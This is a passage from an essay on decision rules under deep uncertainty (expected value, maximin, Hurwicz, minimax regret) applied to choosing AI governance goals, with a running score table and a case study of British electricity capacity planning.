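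The dates should be used with care because forecasters revise them. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had become only slightly shorter and that they felt somewhat more confident. Three months later, Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher had moved from about 2030 to 2027.

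The main cause was a report by METR, which evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that perhaps 80% of the speed-up came from AI itself. Lifland and colleagues calculated that this meant a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Even the most aggressive of their August forecasts had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They deserve credit for publishing the miss, but an analyst who had used the August forecast as a cell weight would have relied on a number that the forecasters themselves abandoned within a quarter.

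The new evidence is hard for outsiders to check. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, and that Anthropic then redacted the most important data as proprietary. METR said it wouldn't be surprised by anything from a 1.3-fold to a 3-fold acceleration.

Others read the situation differently. Zvi thinks the shift towards shorter timelines is right but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that data on internal AI use at OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks than the forecasts imply, and that the gap is growing. He uses little or no data from Anthropic, which has not released the same kind of detail. METR's report is about Anthropic, so both sides could be right about the companies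 they looked at.

Past accuracy is only a limited guide for choosing between forecasters. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress and found that nearly everyone had expected too little, superforecasters and the general public most of all. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress. This counts somewhat against the late dates from the Forecasting Research Institute, but 18 months is a short test for a forecast about 2050. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, 80,000 Hours' review of expert forecasts, concluded that none seemed especially reliable and that together they neither confirm nor rule out that AGI will arrive soon.

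There is less evidence on alignment difficulty, because none of these sources gives a probability that alignment is hard. The closest is the AI Impacts survey, which asked how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10% and the average 18.3%. The analyst can't use these figures as the probability that alignment is hard, because people might manage a hard problem well, and catastrophic misuse could still occur if alignment is easy. Forecasters usually start from how often similar events have happened, but Convergence Analysis points out that there are no earlier transitions to advanced AI to count. The analyst therefore has to use her own judgement to estimate how likely alignment is to be hard and how that probability depends on the other factor.

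### The case for a best guess

The main theoretical argument for maximising expected value, even with such poor sources for the probabilities, comes from the statistician Leonard Savage, who set out axioms for rational choice in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). One is that a person can rank any two options and ranks them consistently, so if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C. Another, the sure-thing principle, is that a cell where two options have the same result should not affect the choice between them. Savage proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy all the axioms chooses as if she were maximising expected value, with some set of probabilities and some measure of how good each outcome is.

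Savage's theorem is a strong result, but it doesn't supply the probabilities. A person who is 99% sure of short timelines and a person who is 1% sure can both satisfy every axiom. The theorem also assumes that people can always rank the options. Someone who says she cannot compare the cap with research, because she has no idea how likely short timelines are, rejects that assumption. Savage's proof gives her no reason to accept it, although she still has to act.

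The philosopher John Broome makes a more practical version of the argument in *Climate Matters* (2012). Climate change also lacks firm probabilities, but he thinks it would be a mistake to give up expected value for that reason and adopt something like a precautionary principle instead. He advises keeping the theory, because its foundations are good, and doing one's best with the probabilities and values.

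One argument for Broome's advice is that a decision can depend on a probability even when nobody states it. If hard alignment is 50% likely, a government that chooses the cap over research is acting as if short timelines were at least 68% likely. If it writes that number down, other people can challenge it. They can also update it when something like the METR report appears, which is harder to do with a general sense that a cap is prudent.

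The obvious objection is that the best guess may be badly wrong. Suppose a government guesses 50% for short timelines and funds research, when better evidence would have supported 90%. At 90%, research has an expected value of 29 and the cap has 41, so the government loses 12 points. If it instead guesses 90% and chooses the cap, it loses 10 points if better evidence would have supported 50%.

A defender of expected value can reply that doubt about a probability is just more uncertainty to average over. If the right figure for short timelines is equally likely to be 10% or 90%, the average is 50%, and research is still the best choice given what the government knows. This reasoning is correct, but it means that a 50% estimate based on years of good evidence and a 50% guess lead to the same decision, and many people think they shouldn't.

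The reply also needs probabilities for the probabilities. Mogensen and Thorstad discuss cases where the evidence doesn't support any single set of probabilities, and note that many philosophers would use a range instead. Someone who uses a range can't say that 10% and 90% are equally likely to be right, so she can't average them. She can still compare the range with the break-even probability. If the range runs from 20% to 60% and the probability of hard alignment is 50%, research has the highest expected value throughout. If it runs from 20% to 90%, as the published forecasts nearly do, expected value alone doesn't determine which goal she should choose.

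## Choosing the goal whose worst cell is least bad (maximin)

Maximin picks the goal whose lowest score across the scenarios is highest. It requires no probabilities, so a government that distrusts every published forecast can still use it. McPhail and colleagues credit the rule to the statistician Abraham Wald, who published *Statistical Decision Functions* in 1950. The economist Harsanyi recalls in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975) that maximin and its variants were the prevailing view of choice under uncertainty for about ten years from the mid-1940s, before expected value displaced them.

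| Policy goal | Lowest score | Where it occurs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Security of model weights | 35 | Short/hard |
| Cap on large training runs | 20 | Short/easy |
| Audits of developers | 10 | Short/hard |
| Public alignment research | 5 | Short/hard |

Security ranks first by 15 points. This ranking reverses the one from expected value with equal weights, which put research first and security last.

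The other twelve scores in the table don't affect the result, provided none drops below the lowest score in its row. Research would stay in last place even if its score in long/hard rose from 95 to 9,500. Audits could score 1,000 in three cells and still lose to security because they score 10 in the fourth.

Maximin requires less information about the outcomes than expected value does. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* points out, the analyst only has to rank the outcomes from worse to better, without saying how much worse one is than another. The same article illustrates the drawback with two options, one scoring 7 and 6 in two scenarios and the other 15 and 5. Maximin favours the first, giving up eight points in one scenario to gain one in the other. That seems far too cautious unless there is an important threshold between 5 and 6.

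### Bad results and bad worlds

The analyst does have to compare outcomes in different cells, such as the cap's 20 in short/easy with security's 35 in short/hard. This is why the cap won earlier, when the scores measured how well the world goes and easy alignment added 20 points. The cap also wins if the world goes 40 points worse in short/hard whatever anyone does. The scores in that column then become −30 for audits, 20 for the cap, −35 for research and −5 for security, and the cap's lowest score is 20.

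Expected-value rankings and regrets again stay the same. Maximin selects the cap whenever short/hard is more than 15 points worse, no matter how much worse. Once one cell is bad enough, every goal has its lowest score there, so maximin selects the goal that does best in that cell.

People who like maximin because they fear disaster should probably score how well the world goes, rather than how much each goal improves it. Research's 5 in short/hard means that research barely helps there, not that it causes a catastrophe. Applied to improvement scores, maximin protects a government against backing something useless, which is a reasonable worry but different from the fear of disaster.

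### One cell more or less

Splitting the short cells by takeoff speed changed the expected-value winner from research to the cap. The split doesn't affect maximin, because copying a column doesn't change the lowest score in any row. This is an advantage when nobody can say which way of dividing the factors is natural.

Removing a column, however, can change which goal maximin picks. If the analyst drops short/hard as implausible, the lowest scores become 55 for audits, 40 for research, 40 for security and 20 for the cap, so audits win. A cell that she thinks very unlikely can decide the result under maximin as long as she keeps it, whereas under expected value it has little influence whether she keeps it or not.

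An analyst can also miss the cell by accident. If her best guess is long/easy and she tests it by changing one factor at a time, she looks at short/easy and long/hard but never at short/hard, and she also ends up choosing audits. Sniedovich (2022), in *Review 2-2022*, makes a similar complaint about info-gap decision theory, a method that measures how far conditions can move from a best estimate before a plan stops meeting its requirements. He argues that info-gap is maximin applied only near the estimate, and that under deep uncertainty there is no reason to expect the truth to lie there. Supporters of info-gap dispute that it is a form of maximin. His objection to looking only near the estimate seems right either way, and it applies to any scenario study built around a central case.

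### Dividing effort between goals

A government can usually pursue more than one goal. Suppose it splits its effort equally between audits and the cap, and half the effort on a goal produces half of that goal's score. The mixture then scores 40, 35, 50 and 60, the same as the averages for the earlier coin toss. These scores are at least as high as security's in every cell.

The coin toss would leave the government with one goal or the other, so it could still end up with a 10. Dividing effort between the two goals guarantees at least 35 in every cell.

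A different division guarantees slightly more. If a is the share of effort spent on audits and the rest goes to the cap, the mixture scores 20 + 40a in short/easy and 60 − 50a in short/hard. The first score rises with a and the second falls, so the lower score is highest where the two are equal, at a = 4/9. This division scores about 37.8 in both short cells, 48.3 in long/easy and 60.6 in long/hard.

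No mixture of the four goals can guarantee more than 37.8. If short/easy has a weight of 5/9 and short/hard a weight of 4/9, audits, the cap and security each average 37.8 and research averages 24.4. No mixture can therefore average more than 37.8, so none can exceed it in both cells. A mixture of eight-ninths security and one-ninth cap also guarantees 37.8, but it does much worse than audits and the cap if timelines are long.

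All of this assumes that scores grow in proportion to effort, which is doubtful for a cap. A law limiting training runs may need monitoring in every major country before it works, and a limit set too high may let through the runs that matter. Suppose 5/9 of the effort produces only a third of the cap's scores. The same mixture then gets 33.3 in short/easy and 24.4 in short/hard, and security alone is safer. Goals can also help each other, which makes the simple calculation too pessimistic. For example, auditors who already inspect developers could also check that developers respect the cap.

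Before accepting a maximin winner, an analyst should check whether a mixture of the losing goals would have a better worst cell. Security wins in the running table mainly because the table lists only single goals, not mixtures.

### Giving the best score some weight

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise in a 1951 discussion paper. The analyst chooses an optimism weight α between 0 and 1 and gives each goal the value

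α × its best score + (1 − α) × its worst score.

An α of 0 gives maximin. An α of 1 gives maximax, which chooses the goal with the highest best score.

| Optimism weight α | Audits | Cap | Research | Security |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 20 | 5 | 35 |
| 0.25 | 23.75 | 31.25 | 27.5 | 36.25 |
| 0.5 | 37.5 | 42.5 | 50 | 37.5 |
| 1 | 65 | 65 | 95 | 40 |

Security's value is 35 + 5α and research's is 5 + 90α. They are equal when 30 = 85α, so security has the highest value when α is below 6/17, about 0.35, and research has the highest value above that. The cap never has the highest value, although it is less than a point below the other two when they tie.

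α expresses an attitude, not a belief, so no discovery about AI could show that it should be 0.3 or 0.6. A person may still know whether her α is above or below 0.35, but that boundary depends heavily on one score. If research scored 950 in long/hard instead of 95, it would win with any α above about 0.03. Maximin gives very high scores too little influence, but Hurwicz's rule can greatly overcorrect for this.

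The rule also leaves out every score between the best and the worst. Audits and the cap have the same best score, 65, but the cap has the better worst score, so it ranks above audits for every α below 1. Yet audits beat the cap by 40 points in short/easy and by 30 in long/easy.

There is a principled reason for using only the lowest and highest scores. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) recounts how Hurwicz looked for conditions that lead to rules of this kind, and how the economist Kenneth Arrow helped him tidy up the result. Their joint paper, *An optimality criterion for decision-making under ignorance* (Arrow and Hurwicz 2011), tries to define complete ignorance. One of its conditions is that merging columns with identical scores should make no difference. Equal weighting breaks this condition, as the takeoff split showed, but rules that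 use only the lowest and highest scores satisfy it.

So someone who knows nothing about the likelihood of the cells has a good argument for ignoring the middle of the table. But few people know that little about AI, and a person who thinks both easy cells are realistic has some reason to care that audits score 40 and 30 points higher there.

### The precautionary case

Hardly anyone defends maximin as a rule for every decision. The legal scholar Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, calls it "a terrible idea" for regulation in general, because it is likely to make people worse off. He gives four conditions under which it becomes attractive: the worst cases are very bad and fairly likely; they are very unlikely but so bad that removing them is still worth the cost; the distribution has a "fat tail", in which very bad outcomes are more likely than merely bad ones; or nobody can assign probabilities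 at all.

In the first two, ordinary cost-benefit analysis may already recommend removing the worst case, so maximin adds little. An analyst might need maximin in the fourth.

The best-known defence for such cases starts from the philosopher John Rawls, who used maximin in his theory of justice but thought it suitable only in special circumstances. Stephen Gardiner adapted Rawls's conditions in 2006 into what he called the Rawlsian Core Precautionary Principle. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets them out, maximin is plausible when:

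- people have no reliable information about how likely the outcomes are;
- they care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees;
- the options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes;
- the threats are realistic.

In Gardiner's example, you choose between an option that gives you either $100 or a bullet and one that gives you either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea how likely the bullet is, the second option looks clearly better, since the extra $50 isn't worth the risk. He thought climate change fitted the conditions too, because disaster was possible, its likelihood was unclear, and the cost of stabilising emissions was large but manageable.

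Harsanyi criticized maximin with a different example. You live in New York and can take a dull, badly paid job there or an excellent one in Chicago, but you would have to fly to Chicago, and the plane might crash. The worst result of the Chicago job is death, so under maximin you should stay in New York, however safe flying is and however much you want the other job. By the same reasoning, he said, you could never cross a street or drive over a bridge. He thought the basic fault of maximin was that an event can determine the whole decision however unlikely you think it is.

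The same thing happens in the running table. Suppose short/hard has a probability of one in a thousand and the other three cells share the rest equally. Research then has an expected value of about 71.6 and security about 40, yet maximin still selects security. Security would have the higher expected value only if research scored below about −31,600 in short/hard.

Some people would accept a number like that if the goal they rejected led to human extinction, but in that case maximising expected value would also lead them to be cautious. Harsanyi thought, more generally, that maximin led to sensible choices only where it did as well, or nearly as well, as maximising expected value, and to bad choices wherever the two rules gave very different results.

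In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Sunstein answers a related charge, that maximin requires infinite risk aversion. He says it would if people knew the probabilities and let a very unlikely outcome decide everything, but where no probabilities exist, they can't know that the outcome they are guarding against is unlikely. This is a good reply to the Chicago example, because people know roughly how safe flying is, so Gardiner's first condition fails.

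Maximin is less convincing when people know a little. Suppose evidence accumulates over several years that short/hard is unlikely. Someone using maximin would choose security throughout those years, then switch to audits on the day someone decides that the cell is no longer realistic. Phillips-Robins (2022) argues in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* that setting a plausibility threshold requires numbers, and that a government with those numbers might as well use them in a cost-benefit analysis.

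Defenders can say that a threat is plausible if it has scientific arguments behind it, whatever its probability. According to the philosopher Hopster, scholars of precaution all seem to agree that a threat must be a realistic possibility, not a far-fetched one. That standard is clear enough to include the short/hard cell, which plenty of researchers take seriously. It would be much harder to apply to a cell such as AGI within a year during a nuclear war, and including one such cell could determine which goal is chosen.

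A policymaker can reject maximin and still favor precaution. *There is no core to precaution*, a reply to Gardiner, argues that no single decision rule captures precaution. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart 2025) counts minimax regret and, in some settings, Hurwicz's rule as cautious rules alongside maximin.

### Whether an AI grid meets the conditions

AI meets the first condition reasonably well. Sunstein asks whether the probability of horrific harm from AI in the next 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%, and doubts that anyone has a basis for answering. But he also thinks complete ignorance is rare, and that regulators can often at least put limits on a probability. Published timeline forecasts are far apart, but they still provide some limits. There is less evidence for setting limits on how difficult alignment will be.

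The second condition is the hardest to meet. Gardiner could argue that the cost of cutting emissions was modest compared with the danger, but Sunstein points out that eliminating the worst cases from AI would also mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. The running table has a milder version of this problem. Choosing security over research gains 30 points in short/hard and gives up 40 in long/easy and 55 in long/hard. Anyone who argues that no gain makes up for a catastrophe would need to show that security prevents one.

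The third condition causes trouble here because it makes sense only if the option maximin selects has an acceptable worst case, and perhaps no option in an AI grid does. The philosopher Lara Buchak uses a simple climate model with this feature in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* (2019). She assumes that drastic climate change, if it happens, wipes out any difference between the policies, so they differ only in how likely they make the disaster and in how well things go without it.

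Suppose short/hard is like that, and all four goals score 0 there because dangerous systems arrive before any goal can help. Every goal's lowest score is then 0, so maximin ties all four. Phillips-Robins describes the same problem for pandemics. Many policies would reduce the danger, but none removes the worst outcome, so the rule gives no guidance.

The usual way to break the tie is lexicographic maximin, which compares the second-lowest scores, then the third-lowest, and so on. Maskin's *Decision-Making Under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice* gives a set of conditions that characterise this rule. In the running table, the rule selects audits, whose second-lowest score is 55. Deleting short/hard would give the same result, so an analyst who chose maximin because she was worried about that cell would end up with a decision it did not affect.

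A near-tie is arguably worse. If the scores in short/hard were 1 for audits, 2 for the cap, 0 for research and 1 for security, the cap would win by one point, and the decision would depend on tiny differences in the cell that people understand least.

Maximin can count against a precaution. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells a case from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson about a dying lake. Adding iron acetate might save it, but would do some harm to animals that drink the water. According to one of three scientific opinions, the lake will die either way, so the worst result of treating it is a dead lake and harmed animals (−17), while the worst result of doing nothing is a dead lake (−12). Under maximin, the better choice is to leave the lake untreated. Hansson accepts this as the cautious choice, but many people would call it giving up. The cap could lose in the same way if it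 failed in the worst cell and also delayed useful technology there.

The case for plain maximin in AI policy therefore looks weak. It is strongest when the goals have similar benefits and only one has a disastrous worst case. Sunstein's advice is similar. He would ask how much worse the worst case is and what must be given up to avoid it, and he still thinks strong protective measures can be reasonable against an AI catastrophe of unknown probability.

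Buchak's alternative gives worse outcomes extra weight without ignoring the others. She argues that reasonable people differ in how much risk they accept, and that when we choose for people whose attitudes to risk we don't know, we should use the most cautious reasonable attitude. In *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments*, Buchak (2023) says that risk aversion of this kind supports precaution better than the absence of sharp probabilities does.

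Unlike maximin, her rule needs probabilities. With four equally likely cells and one of the cautious attitudes she uses as an illustration, a goal's lowest score gets 7/16 of the weight, the next 5/16, then 3/16 and 1/16. Security comes first with 37.8, followed by audits with 36.9, research with 35.6 and the cap with 35. Research would overtake security if its score in long/hard rose above 130, whereas under maximin it would not. The half-and-half mixture of audits and the cap beats all four with 40.9, if effort really does divide that way.

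## Choosing the goal with the smallest maximum regret

A goal's regret in a cell is the best score any listed goal reaches there, minus its own score. Minimax regret picks the goal whose largest regret across all cells is smallest. Like maximin, it needs no probabilities. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (Anderson and Zachary, 2022) credits the rule to a 1951 paper by Leonard Savage, who published his axioms for expected value three years later.

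To apply the rule to the running table, the analyst first finds the best score in each column: 60 in short/easy (audits), 60 in short/hard (the cap), 80 in long/easy and 95 in long/hard (research in both). She then subtracts each score from the best score in its column and finds the largest difference in each row.

| Policy goal | Short/easy | Short/hard | Long/easy | Long/hard | Largest regret |
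| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Audits of developers | 0 | 50 | 15 | 40 | 50 |
| Cap on large training runs | 40 | 0 | 45 | 30 | 45 |
| Public alignment research | 20 | 55 | 0 | 0 | 55 |
| Security of model weights | 20 | 25 | 40 | 55 | 55 |

The cap wins with 45, five points ahead of audits. Security, which won under maximin, ties for last place.

The cap's maximum regret of 45 comes from long/easy, where it does some good but research would do much more. A missed benefit of 45 points adds as much regret as 45 points of damage. This is why security does so badly even though it never scores below 35. In long/hard, it scores 55 points less than research.

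The result is fragile because the choice between the cap and audits can depend on the score of a third goal, research. If research scored 90 in long/easy instead of 80, the cap's regret there would be 55 and audits would have the smallest maximum regret.

### What the subtraction removes

Regrets stay the same when a cell gets better or worse by the same amount for every goal, because the best score in the column changes by that amount too. This saves the analyst from estimating things that are hard to know and that she cannot influence. Anderson and Zachary give the example of planning power stations when Britain may or may not switch its home heating to hydrogen. Under a rule based on total costs, the price of hydrogen infrastructure would affect how many power stations to build, even though the number of power stations has no effect on that price. Similarly, someone using regret to choose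 an AI policy goal needs to know how much difference each goal makes in a world with hard alignment, but not how terrible that world would be.

Minimax regret also works well when a scenario goes badly whichever goal is chosen. In the earlier near-tie, all four goals scored between 0 and 2 in short/hard, and the maximin result depended on that cell alone. No goal's regret there would exceed 2, so the minimax regret result would depend on the other three cells, and research would be chosen with a largest regret of 20.

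Savage thought maximin "ultrapessimistic". Manski (2019), in *Econometrics For Decision Making*, explains the complaint using medical trials. Suppose doctors must choose between two treatments, and it is possible that neither helps anyone. In that worst case the doctors do equally badly however they use the trial results, so maximin gives them no reason to use them. Under minimax regret, that case has zero regret because no other choice would have helped. In common trials with balanced groups, minimax regret comes close to choosing the treatment with the better average result, as most people would do anyway.

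Dividing effort between goals reduces the largest regret by much more than it improved the worst score under maximin. If results are proportional to effort, a government that puts 20% of its effort into audits, 50% into the cap and 30% into research has regrets of 26, 26.5, 25.5 and 23 in the four scenarios. Its largest regret is therefore 26.5, compared with 45 for the cap alone. No division can keep every regret below 26. If the scenarios are weighted 20% on short/easy and 40% each on short/hard and long/easy, audits, the cap and research each have an average regret of 26 and security has 30, so any mixture averages at least 26. The doubts about proportional effort apply here too, especially for the cap.

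### One more option on the list

Suppose someone adds a voluntary code of conduct for AI companies, scoring 80, 0, 20 and 10. It works very well if AGI arrives soon and alignment is easy, because companies can adopt it at once and it doesn't hold back anything useful. It is nearly worthless in the other three scenarios. The code doesn't win under any of the four rules, and with equal weights its expected value is 27.5, the lowest of the five options.

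But the code raises the best score in short/easy from 60 to 80, which adds 20 to every other goal's regret there. The cap's largest regret rises to 60. Audits' regret in that cell rises from 0 to 20, but their largest regret is still the 50 from short/hard, the smallest maximum of any goal. The code comes last, with a largest regret of 85.

The scores for mandatory audits and the legal cap on training runs have not changed. The voluntary code needs to score only a little above 70 in the short/easy scenario to have this effect, so the choice between audits and the cap can depend on how good the code would be in that one scenario.

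The statistician Herman Chernoff raised this objection in 1954, in a passage that Manski quotes in full. Chernoff wrote that minimax regret might select the third of four strategies, then select the second if the fourth became unavailable. He thought the presence of "an undesirable strategy" should not influence the choice among the others. Decision theorists call this requirement the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

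Removing an option can have an even larger effect than adding one. If the government decides it cannot afford public alignment research and removes it from the original list, the best scores on long timelines fall to 65. The largest regrets become 50 for audits, 40 for the cap and 25 for security. Security moves from joint last to first because the government removed another goal that the rule had not chosen.

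Anderson and Zachary prove a general result. If an option is strictly better than all the others in at least one scenario, an analyst can make it win by adding one new option with suitable scores. In the running table this covers audits, the cap and research. Security is never the best in any cell, but a suitable addition can make it win as well:

| Option added to the original four | Its scores | New winner | Winner's largest regret |
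| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | | Cap | 45 |
| Voluntary code | 80, 0, 20, 10 | Audits | 50 |
| Long-term science programme | 0, 0, 0, 130 | Research | 55 |
| Emergency plan for early AGI | 95, 90, 0, 0 | Security | 55 |

None of the three additions wins.

The rule can also produce a cycle when people compare goals two at a time. If the code scored 81 in short/easy instead of 80, the cap would beat audits (a largest regret of 40 against 50), audits would beat the code (21 against 45), and the code would beat the cap (60 against 61). A committee that compared two goals and then compared the winner with the third could choose any of the three, depending on the order.

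So minimax regret only produces a choice from a particular list, not a fixed ranking of goals. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) gives an example in which a player is indifferent between three of her four moves, but strictly prefers one of them once another becomes unavailable. No single preference order can represent both choices.

### Replies to Chernoff

Manski replies that breaking the axiom matters only if it leads to worse outcomes. Maximum regret is the furthest a choice could fall short of the best available one, so a small value means that the choice is nearly the best in every possible state of the world. He also points out that when minimax regret selects a single option, no other option is at least as good in every state and better in at least one, so changing the list of options cannot lead someone to choose a clearly worse one.

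That guarantee holds, but it is weak. None of the four single goals in the running table beats another in every cell, so all four pass Manski's test. The test therefore cannot show whether to choose the cap or audits, the question the code reopened.

Manski also cites the economist Amartya Sen, who argued in 1993 that axioms like Chernoff's are a poor basis for judging a rule unless one considers the context of the decision. People sometimes have good reasons to let the list of options affect their choice. For example, a polite guest who never takes the largest slice of cake will change her choice if the host puts out a larger one. A defender of the regret rule could say that the code changes the context in a similar way, by showing that more can be lost in the short/easy cell than anyone had thought. This seems reasonable if the government might really adopt the code, but less convincing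 if everyone agrees that the government would never have picked it without knowing which cell it is in.

Another way to defend the rule is to state a weaker axiom that it does satisfy. *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences* (Stoye, 2011) compares several versions of minimax regret and gives axioms for each. One condition, as Anderson and Zachary explain it, is that if a new option doesn't beat the best existing option in any scenario, adding it cannot change the choice unless the new option is itself chosen. Security is such an option in the original table, so removing it would not change the regret of any other goal.

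The weaker axiom rules out manipulation by decoys. Shops sometimes display a product plainly worse than the one they want to sell, to make that one look better. *Maximin Safety* (2015) shows that minimax regret is immune to this. Adding a weaker version of audits, scoring 50, 5, 60 and 50, would not make audits rank any higher. To manipulate the rule, someone would have to add an option that is the best in at least one cell. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) adopts the axiom unchanged to derive a version of minimax regret for choices made over time.

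Stoye also interprets a violation of Chernoff's axiom as a sign that a person perceives ambiguity, meaning that she has no single set of probabilities to act on. Someone who maximises expected value with one set of probabilities never changes her mind because of an option she rejects. This explains why people under deep uncertainty might choose as the rule recommends, but it doesn't show that their choice should depend on which other options are on the list.

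Combining the regrets differently wouldn't solve the problem either. Anderson and Zachary prove that, with three or more options, any rule that minimises a continuous, non-decreasing function of the regrets and also satisfies Chernoff's axiom must be expected value with some set of probabilities. They also find that measuring each goal against the median score in a cell, instead of the best, makes the result harder to manipulate with one extreme option. In the running table, the median version selects audits both with and without the code, but removing research from the list makes it switch to security too.

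A partial solution is to combine regret with a range of probabilities. The analyst calculates each goal's expected value under every set of probabilities she thinks reasonable, then looks for the goal whose largest shortfall from the best goal under the same probabilities is smallest. *Maximin Safety* mentions this extension, and *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013) develops a version that gives some sets of probabilities more weight than others.

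Expected value gave no single answer when the probability of short timelines ranged from 20% to 90%. Over the same range, with hard alignment kept at 50%, research is at most 12 points behind the leader in expected value, when short timelines are at 90%. Audits are up to 19.5 points behind, the cap up to 26.5 and security up to 35, all when short timelines are at 20%. Research therefore has the smallest maximum regret. Adding the voluntary code doesn't change this, because the code never has the highest expected value in the range. An option can affect the result only if it is the best choice under some reasonable set of probabilities. For an analyst willing to state a range, this rule looks better than plain minimax regret.

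### When the list is in dispute

In AI governance, people disagree about which goals belong on the list as well as about their scores. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* compared three strategies, but it could have divided the possibilities in many other ways. A company that opposes the cap could stop it from being chosen by getting a voluntary code onto the list with a high enough score in short/easy, without criticising the cap or persuading anyone to adopt the code. Anderson and Zachary warn of the same danger when a public planner chooses between projects submitted by firms.

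Even honest analysts face this problem, because it is a political judgement whether a global agreement on training runs, a government takeover of the leading companies or a total ban is a realistic option. Under minimax regret, that judgement can change the choice between two ordinary policies. An analyst could reduce the risk by deciding which options are realistic before anyone sees the scores. She could also repeat the calculation with each goal left out in turn. In the running table, the cap still has the smallest maximum regret if audits or security are left out but not if research is, which a reader would want to know before calling the cap robust.

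The choice can also depend on whether a government decides about goals together or one at a time. An example from Anderson and Zachary fits AI safety programmes well. Suppose each of two independent programmes wastes 3 points if alignment is easy, and skipping one loses 4 points if alignment is hard. If the government considers them separately, each is worth adopting, because the largest regret is 3 from adopting it and 4 from skipping it. If the government considers them together, the largest regret is 6 from adopting both, 8 from adopting neither, and 4 from adopting just one. Two ministries deciding separately would therefore adopt both programmes, while a cabinet deciding on the whole package would adopt only one, even though the costs and benefits are the same. This cannot happen with expected value, because the programmes' results add up.

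### Least worst regret in British electricity planning

For more than a decade, Britain has used minimax regret, under the name "least worst regret", to make expensive public decisions. The government pays companies to have generating capacity available each winter, through auctions held about one year and about four years ahead. The electricity system operator recommends how much capacity to buy. Buying too little risks blackouts, while buying too much raises bills.

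*Least worst regret analysis for decision making under uncertainty* (Zachary, 2016) examined the 2015 recommendation by National Grid, then the operator, for the winter of 2019–20. National Grid used 19 scenarios, including variants. It priced unmet electricity demand at £17,000 per megawatt-hour and new capacity at £49,000 per megawatt per year. These prices gave a total cost for each amount of capacity in each scenario. The regret for each amount was its total cost minus the lowest possible cost in the same scenario.

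Zachary calculated that 47.8 gigawatts (GW) had the smallest maximum regret. National Grid, which considered only 19 amounts, one for each scenario, recommended 47.9 GW.

Zachary's main criticism is that two scenarios determined the result. Regret grows as the operator buys more in a low-demand scenario and shrinks in a high-demand one, so the largest regret is smallest where the curves for the two most extreme scenarios cross. In 2015 these were a low-demand variant and a cold-winter variant, neither of them among the five main scenarios. The other 17 could have changed considerably without changing the result, provided that none became more extreme than those two. Zachary proves that two such scenarios always exist when the decision is a single quantity and the cost curves are convex (roughly bowl-shaped). He concludes that planners should choose very carefully which extreme scenarios to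 include.

The rule did little harm here. Giving all 19 scenarios equal probability would have led to 48.0 GW, and giving equal probability to just the five main ones would have led to 47.7 GW. Zachary attributes the agreement to scenarios that were fairly evenly spaced and regret curves that had nearly the same shape. AI policy goals are unlikely to meet these conditions. Planners can buy a little more or less capacity, but there is no obvious scale on which audits lie between a cap and public research.

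The method was still in use in 2026. The Panel of Technical Experts (2024), which checks the operator's work for the government, discussed the method and worried that the recommended 6.8 GW for the one-year auction might look increasingly risk-averse. In 2025 the National Energy System Operator (NESO), which had taken over as operator, added a "risk premium" to the least worst regret result for the first time. The Panel of Technical Experts (2025) supported this as an ad hoc measure. DESNZ (2026), the government's energy department, then set final targets of 6.3 GW for the one-year auction and 39.4 GW for the four-year auction.

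The Panel of Technical Experts' *Report on the NESO Electricity Capacity Report 2026* (2026) gives NESO's newest recommendations as 5.0 GW for 2027/28, including a premium of 0.4 GW, and 41.4 GW for 2030/31. The panel explains that the premium became necessary because NESO now handles more of the uncertainty with probability distributions, which leaves fewer separate scenarios for the regret calculation. Without the premium, the target would have been less cautious than in earlier years. This fits Zachary's criticism, since a result that depends on the extreme scenarios will change when some of them are removed.

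The panel expects the method to become fully probabilistic in time, although progress over the past year has been slow. It wants formal criteria for how much risk to accept, instead of a premium chosen to match past decisions. It points out that NESO would share the blame for a blackout but pays none of the cost of buying too much. The panel has no evidence that NESO has substantially exploited its position, but the example shows why it matters who chooses the scenarios. An AI regulator that would be blamed for an accident but not for lost benefits would have a similar reason to favour alarming scenarios.

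Anderson and Zachary see one clear advantage in the rule for public bodies. Because it is a fixed procedure that needs no probabilities, it protects officials from suspicions of favouritism when their decision makes some firms richer. The British experience suggests that this protection has some value, but also that officials may adjust the result when they find it too low.

### "No-regret" policies

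Writers on AI policy often recommend "no-regret" measures, usually in a much weaker sense than minimax regret. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* asks what "no regret" investments societies could benefit from today, whether or not a new risk materialises. This compares an investment with doing nothing, whereas Savage's regret compares it with the best alternative on the list.

The running table illustrates the difference. All sixteen scores are above zero, so achieving any goal is better than not achieving it. Every goal is therefore a no-regret policy in RAND's sense, even security, whose largest regret is 55.

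A goal with no regret in Savage's sense would be the best, or tied for the best, in every cell. In the running table, it would need at least 60, 60, 80 and 95. Such a goal would come first or tie for first under all four rules, so there would be no need to argue about which rule to use.

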